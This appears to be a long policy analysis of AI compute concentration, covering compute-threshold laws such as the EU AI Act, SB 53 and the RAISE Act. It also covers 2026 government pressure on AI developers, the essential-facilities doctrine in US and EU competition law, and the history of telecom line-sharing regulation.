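AI companies' lobbying has had mixed results. OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed SB 1047, and it failed. When developers asked for regulation in 2026, they got little. *Tech CEOs call for AI regulation* (PBS News, 2026) reported in September that Trump and Congress were not rushing to act. *Washington's message to AI execs* (Curi, 2026) reported that by October lawmakers and White House officials had come to see the AI leaders as a serious political liability. That suggests the companies have less influence than their size implies, at least when they want a law passed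 rather than blocked, since blocking one only requires Congress to do nothing.

Competition authorities have the most power before two companies combine. Nvidia abandoned its attempt to buy the chip designer Arm in 2022 after regulators in the United States, Britain and the European Union opposed the deal or opened investigations. Belfield (2023), in *Compute and Antitrust*, notes that opposition from one major regulator can stop a global merger. Belfield also argues that compute is easier to divide than other sources of power in AI. A court could split a cloud company's data centers into two similar sets, but researchers assigned to a new company can quit.

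But the ties between compute owners and developers mostly didn't come from mergers of that kind. Aguirre mapped the relationships among 25 companies and found that AI labs and cloud companies were linked mainly by partnerships. Google bought DeepMind in 2014, long before anyone treated compute as a competition issue. Meta and SpaceXAI built many of their data centers themselves. Authorities therefore had few chances to intervene before these ties formed.

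### Thresholds that training runs can slip under

The EU and two American states apply legal duties to models trained with more than a set amount of computation, called a compute threshold. All three laws put the main duties on the developer rather than on the company that supplies its chips, so they treat Google's own data centers and Anthropic's rented ones alike.

| Law | Threshold (operations) | H100s needed to reach it in a month | Rental cost | Status in December 2026 |
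|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | 10^25 | About 10,000 | $14–21 million | Duties since August 2025, with fines possible from August 2026 |
| California's SB 53 | 10^26 | About 100,000 | $140–210 million | In force since January 2026 |
| New York's RAISE Act | 10^26 | About 100,000 | $140–210 million | Signed in December 2025, takes effect in January 2027 |

The chip and cost figures assume 40% utilization and $2 to $3 per chip-hour.

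Under the EU's law, a general-purpose model above the threshold is presumed to pose "systemic risk". Its developer must notify the European Commission, test the model, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the model from theft. Fines can reach 3% of worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher. At its third-quarter rate, Anthropic's revenue is about $68 billion a year, so its maximum fine would be about $2 billion.

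SB 53 applies its strictest duties to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, which must publish a safety framework. All frontier developers must report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days. The largest penalty is $1 million per violation, and Anthropic earns that much in about eight minutes. The RAISE Act is similar but requires reports within 72 hours and allows fines of up to $3 million for repeat violations. The Trump administration prefers a single national policy, and a December 2025 executive order told the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court.

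When Newsom vetoed SB 1047, he objected that regulating only the largest and most expensive models could give the public a false sense of security, because smaller models might be just as dangerous. A year later he signed SB 53, which uses the same training-compute threshold of 10^26 operations. Jared Kaplan has disclosed that most of Anthropic's 2026 Claude models, including some at the frontier, used less than that. This illustrates Newsom's objection, because SB 53 requires a public report only for new models above the threshold. Anthropic has to publish a framework only if it has trained, or started training, at least one such model.

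The EU's lower threshold of 10^25 operations lasts longer, but more efficient training weakens it too. If training methods become three times as efficient each year, a capability that takes 10^26 operations today will take about 3.3 × 10^25 next year and less than 10^25 in a little over two years. The Commission can cover a model below the threshold based on other evidence, such as its number of users, and it can change the threshold itself. California's technology department has to recommend updates every year, but the legislature would have to pass them.

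Lowering the threshold would only partly solve the problem. A run of 10^25 operations costs $14 million to $21 million, which a well-funded startup can afford, so a threshold low enough to cover every frontier model will increasingly cover developers far from the frontier.

Thresholds also depend on companies reporting their compute use honestly. If a company rents its chips, an outsider can compare its report with the supplier's bills, but an integrated company's report is much harder to check. This is partly why Heim and colleagues wanted cloud companies to act as verifiers.

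### How Washington used its power in 2026

The American government also put pressure on developers in other ways during the year. In February, Trump said he had directed all federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology after the company refused to let the military use its models for all lawful purposes. Anthropic had objected to mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. The Pentagon then designated the company a supply-chain risk. In August, a federal district court largely sided with Anthropic, finding that the government had retaliated against it in violation of the First Amendment. A divided appeals court panel upheld the designation in September, and Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, as Nolan reported.

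The Pentagon did all this through its power as a customer, without needing control over compute. Anthropic warned investors that the dispute could make other customers delay purchases or demand extra protections. A broader ban on dealings between Anthropic and military contractors would also have affected Anthropic's access to compute, because Amazon, Google and Microsoft supply both Anthropic and the Pentagon.

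This example of government leverage is awkward for safety because the government punished a developer for keeping restrictions on its own models, which gives other developers a reason to have fewer.

The November export rule is closer to what Sastry and colleagues had in mind, because the government used its control over American chips to decide who may rent them abroad. But the rule restricts customers by nationality, regardless of how carefully they train their models, so an American company that trains on its own chips at home is unaffected.

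In a third case, The New York Times reported in early December that the National Security Agency had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause their cryptography research and limit further work to a small team that would coordinate with the agency. The companies had told the government about weaknesses their models had found. In a joint statement on December 5, they didn't announce a pause, but said they had restricted access to the findings and were adding safeguards to keep their models from helping to develop new attacks. An informal request like this is practical only because so few companies can do the work. But outsiders can't easily assess such a request, and the companies can choose how much of it to accept.

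These cases show that the government can act quickly against a developer when it sees a national security interest. They are weaker evidence that it could supervise a training run, because none of them required officials to know what was happening inside a data center.

### Amodei's proposals

In November, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) set out principles for a federal law covering frontier developers. Developers would have to assess the risks of their models, submit to outside testing and accept evaluators inside their companies. The government could block training it considered too risky. Amodei also included the 60-to-90-day wait, but opposed a general pause.

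Embedded evaluators would replace some of the information regulators lose when a developer owns its compute. A regulator that can't ask an outside compute supplier about a Google training run could ask its own people inside Google. They could also see things no cloud company can, such as whether the developer ran a safety test and what it did with the result. The weakness is that they might not stay independent, since they would rely on the company for access and might hope to work there later.

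The power to block training would be harder to enforce against an integrated company. If Anthropic ignored an order, the government could tell its compute suppliers to cut it off, but with Google it would have to impose fines, go to court or restrict the company's supply of future chips. A company with as much to lose as Google would probably obey a court order, so this difference matters mainly for violations that nobody outside the company knows about.

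*Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* (Terry, 2026) described a cool response to the plan outside Anthropic. Axios reported that David Sacks, an adviser to Trump, called it "regulatory capture", meaning that the industry would shape the rules to suit itself. Political Wire's *AI Giants Beg for New Regulations* (2026) also suggested that the companies might want rules that block new competitors. Sacks had argued in September that developers don't need Washington's permission to slow down, according to *David Sacks Just Called Big AI's Bluff* (Bolt, 2026). Each company can slow down on its own, as Anthropic's 14-day wait shows, but that doesn't answer Amodei's concern about competitors who keep going.

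Whether the charge of regulatory capture is fair depends largely on which companies the law covers. Amodei wants it to cover frontier developers, but a threshold of 10^26 operations per model could miss most of Anthropic's own 2026 models, and a much lower one would burden small companies, as critics fear. A revenue test like California's avoids some of these problems, but it would miss a well-funded lab with no products, such as Safe Superintelligence.

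Lawmakers could instead count all the compute a developer controls, including what it uses for experiments. By Epoch AI's median estimates, each of the five leading developers had more than 500,000 H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, so a threshold at that level would have covered all of them and exempted most startups. The threshold would need to rise as developers add compute. For developers that rent, regulators could check the total against their suppliers' bills. For Google, regulators would need to know how much of the company's compute DeepMind uses, which Epoch AI could estimate only roughly.

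## Is AI compute an essential facility in law?

An AI developer cut off by its compute supplier would want a court to make the supplier sell. It would probably argue that compute is an essential facility, meaning an asset that rivals can't do without or duplicate, and that a court may therefore order its owner to share. American judges developed this doctrine over the twentieth century, and European judges have their own version. No court appears to have applied either one to AI compute.

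### Railroads, power lines and telephones

The essential facilities doctrine started with the railroad terminals of St. Louis. Fourteen railroad companies jointly owned the association that controlled the terminals, according to the Terminal Railroad Association of St. Louis' *Appellees' Statement and Brief* (1911). A later government filing, *Brief for the United States*, explains that the local geography made it impossible for any railroad to enter the city without using them. The U.S. Supreme Court ruled against the owners in *United States v. Terminal Railroad Association of St. Louis* (1912). It let them keep the terminals combined, but only if they served every railroad impartially and let outsiders join on reasonable terms.

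Otter Tail, an electric company, served several hundred towns in Minnesota and the Dakotas. When some towns decided to run their own local networks, it refused to sell them wholesale power or carry power they had bought elsewhere. In 1973 the Supreme Court held that Otter Tail had illegally used its control of transmission lines to protect its retail business.

A decade later, that case supplied the main analogy for the Seventh Circuit's *MCI Communications Corp. v. AT&T Co.* (1983), a federal appeals ruling. MCI sold long-distance service and needed AT&T's local networks to reach its customers. AT&T refused to connect it for some services. When a court briefly forced AT&T to make the connections, it dismantled them as soon as another court lifted the order. The Seventh Circuit set out four things that a plaintiff has to prove:

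1. A monopolist controls the essential facility.
2. A competitor can't practically or reasonably duplicate it.
3. The monopolist has denied the competitor the use of it.
4. The monopolist could feasibly provide it.

MCI proved all four elements of the essential facilities test. AT&T's local networks contained millions of miles of cable, so duplicating them would have made no economic sense, and regulators wouldn't have authorized it.

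### Why the Supreme Court lost enthusiasm

The defendant in *Aspen Skiing* (1985) owned three of the four ski mountains in Aspen, Colorado, and for years had sold a joint ticket with the owner of the fourth. After repeatedly demanding a larger share of the proceeds, it canceled the ticket, then refused to sell its rival lift tickets even at the retail price. The Supreme Court upheld a jury verdict against the company because the jury could reasonably conclude that it had given up short-term profit to weaken a smaller competitor.

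The U.S. Supreme Court was much less sympathetic in *Verizon Communications Inc. v. Law Offices of Curtis V. Trinko, LLP* (2004), known as *Trinko*. A 1996 law required Verizon to share its telephone network with competitors. Verizon left many of their orders unfilled, and regulators made it pay $13 million. A New York law firm, a customer of one of those competitors, then sued under Section 2 of the Sherman Act, which bans monopolization. The Court rejected the claim. The ski company in the earlier case had ended a partnership it once chose to enter, which suggested that it wanted to harm its rival. Verizon had dealt with its rivals only because the law required it to, so its reluctance to share its network was not evidence of the same motive.

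Justice Antonin Scalia's opinion also gives general reasons against forced sharing. Companies may invest less in infrastructure if they have to share it, and their rivals may not build their own. Compulsory negotiations between competitors can help them collude. A court that orders sharing also has to set the price, the quantity and the other terms, which turns judges into "central planners". It then has to supervise the arrangement and hear many technical complaints.

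A judge would find it hard to price compute. An order to supply 100,000 H100s for a year covers 876 million chip-hours. At $2 an hour, roughly the market rate in 2024, that comes to $1.8 billion. At the $5.27 an hour that Anthropic agreed to pay SpaceX in 2026, it comes to $4.6 billion, although some of SpaceX's chips may be faster. The judge would have to set a price and keep revising it as the market moved.

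In *Trinko*, the Supreme Court neither recognized nor rejected the essential-facilities doctrine. It said only that the doctrine serves no purpose where rivals already have access, as they did under the Telecommunications Act of 1996. Spulber and Yoo (2007), in *Mandating Access to Telecom and the Internet*, thought it unclear whether later courts would read the opinion as barring every antitrust claim for access.

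In the 2009 linkLine case, the Court also rejected a claim by internet providers that bought wholesale lines from AT&T and complained that its wholesale and retail prices left them no room to compete. According to FindLaw's summary of the ruling, AT&T could lawfully have stopped supplying them altogether, so it didn't have to supply them at the prices they wanted. A compute owner in the United States can therefore legally squeeze a rival's margin, unless it has a duty to sell to that rival or sells its own product below cost to drive the rival out.

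### What survives in American law

Some lower courts still accept the doctrine. AliveCor made software that used heart-rate data from the Apple Watch to detect an irregular heartbeat. In 2018 Apple switched to a different heart-rate algorithm and stopped sharing the old algorithm's data, which broke AliveCor's software. Around the same time, Apple launched its own heart-rhythm feature. In *AliveCor, Inc. v. Apple Inc.* (2026), the Ninth Circuit treated essential facilities as a separate exception to the rule that companies can choose whom they deal with, and restated substantially the same four elements.

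AliveCor still lost, because Apple's own feature didn't use the old data and Apple shared the data that the feature did use. Nobody needed the old data to compete. The judges didn't think it mattered whether AliveCor could have made a better product with it. By the same reasoning, a developer couldn't demand Google's newest TPUs just because they would improve its models. It would have a better case if Google trained Gemini on chips far superior to anything else on the market and didn't rent them to anyone.

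Wong-Ervin, Sandford and colleagues (2026), in *Antitrust Antidote*, find it troubling that the Ninth Circuit kept the doctrine alive. Some other courts require a company to deal with a rival only if it ended a profitable relationship, as the ski company did. The paper also cites the economist Dennis Carlton's argument that if sharing were efficient, the two companies would have a reason to agree on it without a court. But the arrangement that is best for the two companies may be worse for their customers. Google and Anthropic, for example, might earn more in total if one of them left the market.

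### Europe's easier route

Article 102 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union bans the abuse of a dominant position. Noerr's *Easier access to (non-)essential digital platforms and other facilities* (2025) describes *Bronner* (1998) as the landmark case on refusing access to a facility. Bronner, the publisher of a small Austrian newspaper, wanted to use a much larger publisher's nationwide home-delivery network. The Court of Justice held that a refusal is abusive only if it is likely to eliminate all competition from the company seeking access, has no objective justification, and concerns something indispensable, for which there is no actual or potential substitute. Bronner could distribute its newspaper by mail and through shops and kiosks instead. It also couldn't rely on its small size, because it had to show that a second network would be unprofitable even for a publisher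 as large as the network's owner.

That test is very hard to meet for compute. A court would have to ask whether a company as large as Google could build a second compute fleet, and Amazon, Microsoft and Meta have already built their own.

Later rulings made it easier to win without meeting Bronner's test in full. In 2007 the EU's lower court upheld a decision against Microsoft, which had refused to give rival makers of server software the information their products needed to work well with Windows. The court accepted that a refusal that threatened all *effective* competition could be illegal even if a few rivals survived in small niches.

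Slovak Telekom, a telephone company, had a legal duty to open its local lines to competitors but offered them unfair terms. In 2021 the Court of Justice held that the European Commission didn't need to prove that the lines were indispensable. The Bronner test, which requires that proof, protects a company's freedom to refuse access, and an order to improve the terms interferes with that freedom much less than an order to start dealing. A European developer could therefore challenge high prices or poor service from a dominant cloud company without proving that the company's compute was indispensable.

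In February 2025 the Court went further in a case about charging electric cars. The Italian utility Enel wanted its charging app, JuicePass, to work on Android Auto, Google's software for displaying apps on a car's screen. Google refused, and Italy's competition authority fined it €102 million (Reuters, *Google loses fight on Android Auto access, bodes ill for Big Tech*, 2025). The authority had tried to satisfy Bronner's test by arguing that people had no safe and convenient alternative while driving (Castillo de la Torre, *Android Auto (C-233/23)*, 2025). Google replied that drivers were using JuicePass more and more without Android Auto (the law firm Van Bael & Bellis, 2025).

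The Court held that when a dominant company has built a digital platform for others to use as well as itself, refusing a rival access can be illegal even if access isn't indispensable and would only make the rival's product more attractive. Clifford Chance's *EU Court Rules* (2025) explains that the owner may have to develop the missing technical connection, in return for appropriate payment. Crofts (2025), in *Google must grant Android Auto interoperability despite no 'indispensability,' EU court rules*, adds that the owner can still refuse in order to protect the platform's security or integrity.

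This matters for a public cloud because its whole business is renting machines to other companies. Google used TPUs only for its own services until 2018, when it started renting them to cloud customers. The capacity it sells through Google Cloud resembles the platform in Android Auto, while the chips it reserves for Gemini are more like Bronner's delivery network. A rival refused access to Google's cloud could argue that it doesn't have to prove indispensability, but it would have to prove it to get the chips reserved for Gemini.

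However, a court might not see a cloud as a digital platform in this sense. *Landmark Judgment in Refusal to Deal Doctrine* argues that the ruling shouldn't extend beyond digital platform markets, and that it's unclear how to tell whether a company built a platform for others. Sharing a cloud is also a bigger burden on its owner. Letting JuicePass onto Android Auto would have taken some engineering but wouldn't have pushed another app off, whereas a chip that Google rents to one developer is unavailable to everyone else.

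| What the compute owner does, if it has a monopoly or a dominant position | United States | European Union |
|---|---|---|
| Keeps chips that it has never rented out | Usually legal | Legal unless access is indispensable |
| Stops selling to one rival what it still sells to others | Possibly illegal, as in Aspen and Otter Tail | Possibly illegal even if access isn't indispensable |
| Charges a rival so much that it can't make a profit | Usually legal | Possibly illegal |
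| Gives a rival slower service than its own lab | Usually legal | Possibly illegal |

### Finding a monopolist

Two imaginary disputes show how MCI's four elements might apply to compute. In one, Google refuses to sell Anthropic any more TPU capacity but keeps selling it to other customers. In the other, SpaceX ends Anthropic's lease of Colossus capacity on 90 days' notice.

Anthropic would struggle to prove the first element, monopoly power, in both disputes. Google owned about a quarter of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, and SpaceXAI owned about 3%. In a 1945 case against the aluminum company Alcoa, Judge Learned Hand wrote that 90% of a market was enough for a monopoly, that 60% or 64% was doubtful, and that 33% was certainly too little. European courts generally presume dominance at 50% and have occasionally found it at about 40%.

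In a recent American case against a cloud company, the court considered an alleged 40% share too small to support a claim of attempted monopolization, according to JD Supra's *Washington Court Dismisses Antitrust Claims Against Cloud Computing Company*. The plaintiff hadn't adequately explained why rival clouds couldn't expand if the company tried to take over the market. In a severe chip shortage, rivals might be unable to expand, so a judge might take the same share more seriously.

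Anthropic could also argue that the relevant market is TPU capacity alone, most of which Google controls. AliveCor sued Apple over a market limited to heart-rhythm apps for the Apple Watch, and Apple didn't contest that definition on appeal. Google surely would contest a TPU-only market, and Anthropic would have a hard time defending it, since it runs Claude on four companies' chips. A smaller developer whose software works only on TPUs would have a stronger argument, though it might have to explain why it chose to depend on them.

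### Building or renting a substitute

In the Ninth Circuit, a facility is essential only if it is "otherwise unavailable". Nobody could sensibly have built a second local telephone network to compete with AT&T's, but companies build new AI data centers all the time, and Anthropic opened its first dedicated site in 2026. A startup with $3 billion couldn't build a fleet like Google's, but it could rent chips from someone else.

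Anthropic's best argument would be that it could not replace SpaceX's chips quickly enough. It normally buys compute 12 to 18 months ahead, so if it had arranged no replacement, 90 days' notice could leave it short for 9 to 15 months. That is longer than the average lead of the best closed models over open-weight ones. In MCI's case, the Seventh Circuit accepted that a delay had done substantial harm because it came while the company was starting up. But that finding was about damage, and the court had already concluded that MCI could never have duplicated the network.

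### Proving a refusal

Anthropic currently has no refusal to complain about, because Google has increased its supply. Even if Google turned down new orders, it could point out that Anthropic still had access under a contract worth at least $121.3 billion. Google could also offer more capacity at a price Anthropic wouldn't pay, and linkLine would make that hard to challenge in an American court. SpaceX's departure would be a clearer refusal, but Anthropic had agreed that SpaceX could leave.

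*Aspen Skiing* fits the Google dispute better than the essential-facilities doctrine. Google chose to supply Anthropic, sells the same service to the public, and would be turning down a customer willing to pay full price. But Anthropic would have to show that Google sacrificed profit to harm it. With the invented margins used earlier, Google would lose 30 by refusing Anthropic and recover 25 by renting the same chips to another tenant. A shortage therefore makes squeezing a rival more profitable, and it also removes most of the profit sacrifice that Anthropic would need as evidence.

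### Sharing a full data center

The four elements come from an earlier case about a football stadium in Washington. One question was whether a second team could play there without interfering with the first. Unlike a stadium, which is empty on most days, AI chips are usually in use during a shortage. The Seventh Circuit also noted that the owner of a building may turn applicants away for lack of space or because their finances are unsound.

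If its data centers were full, Google could defend itself by showing that it had rationed new capacity by a neutral rule, such as order of arrival. It would have a harder time explaining why every customer except Anthropic was still getting more chips. A court that ruled for Anthropic would have to decide whether to take the chips from Gemini, from advertising or from other cloud customers, who would not be parties to the case.

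A supplier might also say that it refused for safety reasons. AT&T claimed that it had denied MCI's connections in the public interest, and the Seventh Circuit accepted that a company could defend a refusal by showing it believed in good faith that regulatory policy required it. The jury didn't believe AT&T. This defense would be harder still for SpaceX if it used the right Musk claims to take back its chips on safety grounds, because no federal policy requires compute suppliers to refuse dangerous customers and SpaceX would gain commercially from the refusal.

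### When several owners act together

The five hyperscalers together hold 71% of the world's AI compute, which would be a monopoly-sized share if one company held it. American courts generally don't add up the shares of independent companies to find a monopoly. But the companies could violate Section 1 of the Sherman Act if they agreed with each other to exclude a developer.

The St. Louis railroads were in roughly that position. In Trinko, the Supreme Court distinguished their case because joint action is more dangerous to competition and easier to remedy. A judge only has to let the outsider in on the same terms as the members, without working out a market price. The closest AI equivalent would be a data center or chip plant that several developers owned together and closed to a competitor. But the hyperscalers mostly own their fleets separately and compete to rent them out.

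Article 102 applies to abuse by "one or more" companies, so several can be dominant together in Europe even without a formal agreement. A plaintiff would have to show that each company could see what the others were doing and that they could punish any that departed from their common policy. Compute contracts are largely secret, and Google, Amazon and Microsoft all supply Anthropic, so there is little sign of a common policy against the company.

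### The argument over AI

Shishene Jing, who worked on the FTC's study of AI partnerships, makes the most direct case for applying the essential-facilities doctrine to an AI input, Nvidia's chips. Nvidia dominates the supply of AI chips and is much closer to being a monopolist than any cloud company. It also owns stakes in OpenAI, xAI and CoreWeave. Jing thinks that if Nvidia refused to supply chips to developers it hadn't invested in, it could violate both the essential-facilities doctrine and the rule from *Aspen Skiing*. But Jing knows of no public evidence that Nvidia has done this, and accepts that *Trinko* greatly narrowed both kinds of claim.

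Belfield thinks access orders, like breakups, would suit compute because chips are easier to count and hand over than data or talent. Others prefer regulating the cloud to litigation. *How to Regulate the Cloud* (2025) cites work by Tejas Narechania and Ganesh Sitaraman on an "antimonopoly approach" to AI, and by the Open Markets Institute, an anti-monopoly group, on the cloud as critical infrastructure.

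Lawsuits are also slow. Stucke and Ezrachi argue in *Antitrust & AI supply chains* that keeping a market open is far easier than reopening it after one company has taken over. MCI went to court for its connections in 1973 and won its appeal in 1983. AliveCor sued in 2021 and lost in January 2026. A developer that lost its chip supply would fall far behind before it won such a case.

Opponents argue that competitors usually find a way around a supposedly essential facility. Wong-Ervin and colleagues quote Judge Douglas Ginsburg to this effect, particularly for fast-moving technologies. Anthropic's record supports this, since it reached the frontier on chips rented from several suppliers. But according to the same passage, data is easier to work around than a physical structure, and data centers are physical structures. Barnett adds that technology leaders can fall quickly, as Nokia and BlackBerry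 did after the iPhone. CERRE's *A Competition Policy for Cloud and AI* (2025) found signs that intense competition in AI could last, and its example of a possible chokepoint was access to certain datasets.

The closest recent American case involved a food ingredient. The makers of David protein bars bought the only producer of a plant-based fat substitute and stopped supplying other food companies. Wong-Ervin and colleagues report that a New York court dismissed those companies' claims in February 2026. The companies hadn't argued that less of the ingredient would be made, and they hadn't properly defined the market for foods containing it. An AI company that bought a cloud provider and kept all its chips could make a similar defense, because the total number of chips would stay the same.

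Europe has moved faster. In the first half of 2026, the European Commission imposed interim measures on Meta in its first abuse-of-dominance case centered on AI, according to Goodwin's *Antitrust & Competition Technology 1H 2026 Update* (2026). Interim measures are temporary orders that apply during an investigation. The dispute concerns rival AI assistants' access to customers through WhatsApp, not access to compute. But it shows that the Commission is willing to step in before a rival has disappeared, as a developer without chips would need it to do.

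### How the two disputes would probably end

In the United States, Anthropic would probably lose both disputes. Google's share of compute is too small for a monopoly, and even a court that accepted a narrower market would hesitate to set the price and quantity of chips. Anthropic would have a serious case against Google if Google grew much larger, the other clouds had nothing left to rent, and Google singled out Anthropic while serving everyone else. Even then, Anthropic would do better to rely on *Aspen Skiing* than on the essential-facilities doctrine.

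In the EU, Anthropic would also probably lose a case against Google today, but only because Google isn't dominant in compute. If Google became dominant, Anthropic could use the Android Auto ruling to challenge a refusal to supply cloud capacity without proving that it had no alternative. Google would then have to justify the refusal, and a real shortage might be enough.

SpaceX would very likely win an essential-facilities case in either place because it owns too little compute. It also built Colossus to train its own models, so a European court would probably apply Bronner's stricter test. Anthropic's protection against losing its Colossus capacity is its contract, which gives it 90 days.

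## What happened when telephone companies had to share their lines?

Courts seldom make a company supply its rivals, but lawmakers sometimes do. The best-documented example involves local telephone networks. Starting in the late 1990s, the United States and Europe made telephone companies lease parts of these networks to competitors on terms that regulators set, a policy called access regulation.

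### From the AT&T breakup to the 1996 Act

AT&T ran most of America's telephone system until it settled a government antitrust suit in 1982. When the breakup took effect in 1984, AT&T kept its long-distance and equipment businesses, and seven new regional companies took over its local networks. The settlement did not bring competition to local service, so most households still had only one company to choose from for it.

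Congress tried to end the local telephone monopolies with the Telecommunications Act of 1996. The U.S. Code's *Interconnection* (2011) section requires an established local company (an incumbent) to connect rivals' networks to its own at the same quality it gives itself. The incumbent must also lease rivals separate pieces of its network, such as the wire to a customer's home, wherever this is technically feasible. It must sell them its retail services at wholesale prices and make room for their equipment in its buildings. Verizon's failure to fill rivals' orders for this kind of access led to the *Trinko* case.

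The Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which regulates telephone companies, had to decide which pieces to include and how to price them. For the first decision, the Act required it to consider whether going without a piece would "impair" a rival's ability to offer service.

### Two ways to price a line

The FCC's price rule was TELRIC, short for total element long-run incremental cost. State regulators estimated what each piece of the network would cost over the long run if the incumbent used the most efficient technology available and the cheapest layout, keeping only the locations of its existing switching buildings. They then added a reasonable share of common costs, but did not consider what the incumbent had actually paid for its wires.

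Some incumbents wanted efficient component pricing instead. This rule starts from a similar cost and adds the profit the owner loses when a rival takes its customer.

Suppose an incumbent sells telephone service for $50 a month. The line costs it $20 a month, including a normal return on its investment, and switching, billing and customer service cost another $15, which leaves a profit of $15. TELRIC sets the price of leasing the line at $20. Efficient component pricing adds the incumbent's $15 profit, which makes the price $35. The table also shows a higher price of $40.

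| Monthly price of the leased line | Profit of a rival with the same $15 of other costs, selling at $50 | Owner's profit on the leased line |
|---|---|---|
| $20 (TELRIC) | $15 | $0 |
| $35 (efficient component pricing) | $0 | $15 |
| $40 (margin squeeze) | –$5 | $20 |

At $35, a rival can match the $50 price only if its other costs are $15 or less, so companies less efficient than the incumbent stay out. The incumbent earns $15 whether it keeps the customer or leases the line, so it gains nothing by sabotaging the rival. But customers keep paying close to the monopoly price. A rival with other costs of $12 could charge as little as $47 under efficient component pricing and $32 under TELRIC. The FCC rejected efficient component pricing because it took existing retail prices as given and had no way to move them toward competitive levels. Supporters replied that the forgone profit would shrink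 as retail prices fell.

At a lease price of $40, the rival has $10 left to cover $15 of costs, so it loses money on every customer even though it is as efficient as the incumbent. This is a margin squeeze. The incumbent could get the same result by keeping the lease at $35 and cutting its retail price to $45. With the lease at $20, it would have to charge less than $35 to squeeze the rival, which is below its own cost. A low regulated lease price therefore makes a squeeze expensive for the incumbent. This matters in the United States because antitrust law rarely forbids a squeeze, as linkLine showed.

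TELRIC was hard on companies with old networks. An incumbent whose lines cost $28 a month would lose $8 on each one it leased out. The incumbents also argued that nobody would build a line when they could lease one for what an ideal line would cost.

The Supreme Court upheld TELRIC in *Verizon v. FCC* (2002). It pointed out that actual lease prices lagged behind technology, because agreements usually ran for three or four years, so an entrant could still gain by building something better. It also thought that low lease prices could encourage entrants to build. For example, if the parts that nobody can sensibly duplicate lease for $100 and an entrant can provide its own switch for $7, it can offer service for $107. If the lease costs $110 instead, an entrant that can afford only $107 stays out and never buys the switch.

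The Court relied mainly on the entrants' claim, which the incumbents didn't dispute, that they had invested $55 billion in new facilities between 1996 and 2000. Those years included a boom in telecom stocks, so the figure can't show how much entrants would have built under another rule. Justice Stephen Breyer, who dissented in part, objected that companies sharing a facility don't compete over that facility.

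### The entrants' rise and retreat

Many entrants leased the line and the switching together from the incumbent, an arrangement called the platform, so they could sell telephone service with hardly any network of their own. The figures below come from the FCC's *Local Telephone Competition* (2008). The last row subtracts cable lines from all the lines that entrants owned.

| | Dec. 1999 | June 2004 | June 2005 | Dec. 2007 |
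|---|---|---|---|---|
| Entrants' share of all lines | 4.3% | 17.8% | 19.1% | 18.1% |
| Lines leased with switching | 0.5 million | 17.1 million | 14.6 million | 5.5 million |
| Entrants' own lines over cable | 0.3 million | 3.3 million | 4.6 million | 8.4 million |
| Entrants' other own lines | 2.4 million | 4.1 million | 4.6 million | 3.3 million |

The 2005 peak partly reflects a change in reporting, because small carriers first had to submit figures that June. Entrants did best with large customers, with 29% of the lines to bigger businesses and institutions at the end of 2004 but only 15% of those to homes and small businesses, according to *Federal Communications Commission Releases Data on Local Telephone Competition* (2005).

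The incumbent telephone companies lost their challenge over price but won on which parts of their networks they had to share. In 1999 the Supreme Court ruled that the FCC had interpreted "impair", a term in the legal test for what must be shared, too broadly. In Verizon's *Supreme Court Strikes Down Blanket Unbundling Rules*, William Barr, who had argued the incumbents' case, said the decision "sounds the death knell of sham unbundling".

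In 2002 a federal appeals court in Washington rejected the FCC's second attempt. LexPlug's case summary, *United States Telecom Ass'n v. Federal Communications Commission*, explains that the FCC had to connect impairment to something like natural monopoly, in which one network can serve everybody more cheaply than two. Higher costs for a newcomer weren't enough, since newcomers to any industry have them. The FCC also had to consider competition from other technologies, such as cable. The same court threw out much of the next version in March 2004.

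That December, the FCC ended the duty to lease the platform. Entrants had 12 months to move their existing residential customers off it and couldn't add new ones at the discounted rates, according to Internet News' *FCC Grants Bells More Local Relief*. The two Democratic commissioners dissented, fearing the change would end local telephone competition.

By December 2007, the number of lines leased with switching had dropped by two-thirds since 2004. Entrants kept about 18% of the market largely because cable companies, which already had wires into people's homes, had started selling telephone service. The total number of lines was also shrinking as people switched to mobile phones. Some of the leased lines also dropped out of the entrants' count because AT&T and Verizon had merged with some of their competitors.

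### Britain and Openreach

Britain kept its sharing rules and reorganized the company that had to follow them. BT, the former state telephone monopoly, owned 5,587 local exchanges with copper lines to about 28 million homes and businesses. A rival could resell a broadband connection that BT still ran (bit-stream access), or install its own equipment in the exchange and take control of the customer's line (local loop unbundling). Unbundling cost about £100,000 per exchange, according to *Unbundling the incumbent* (Nardotto, Valletti and Verboven, 2014), and a company that left couldn't recover most of that.

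Rivals had complained for years that BT favored its own retail business. In 2005 BT agreed with Ofcom, the communications regulator, to put its local network into a new division called Openreach, which started work in January 2006. Openreach had its own management and had to serve BT's retail business and its competitors on equal terms, but BT still owned it. Economists call this functional separation. Nardotto and colleagues report no claims of discrimination after 2005, though they mention allegations that BT had slowed the lines it ran for bit-stream customers.

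Unbundling then grew quickly. Between the end of 2005 and the end of 2009, the share of British broadband subscribers served by companies using unbundled lines rose from 2% to 38%, while the share served through bit-stream fell from 41% to 15%. BT's retail share barely changed. By 2009, about 85% of telephone lines ran to an exchange with at least one of these competitors.

Entrants chose busy, profitable exchanges first, where many people would have bought broadband anyway. To allow for this, Nardotto and colleagues followed about 4,300 exchanges in England and Wales over 17 quarters and compared changes in take-up between exchanges with and without an entrant. An entrant raised take-up by about 2.5 percentage points at first, but the gain shrank by about 0.4 points a quarter and was gone within about a year and a half. Using a second method, they estimated that by the end of 2009 take-up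 was 4.2 points lower in exchanges with entrants. The study concludes that unbundling brought broadband sooner but did not bring it to more people in the end. Cable, which had its own wires and no duty to share them, raised take-up by about two points throughout.

The lasting gain was in speed. The study used more than 900,000 speed tests from 2009 and controlled for factors such as the time of day and the customer's distance from the exchange. It found that unbundled lines were 18.6% faster than BT's own, while bit-stream lines, which BT ran on its rivals' behalf, were 16.9% slower. Among the entrants, O2's lines were 66% faster than BT's, and Orange's were only about 6% faster.

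BT's lines were no faster in exchanges with entrants than in exchanges without them. But BT sold the same packages nationwide, so if competition had pushed it to improve, it would have improved everywhere, and this comparison would not have shown it. The study also had no price data, so it doesn't show whether customers were better off overall.

### Did sharing discourage investment?

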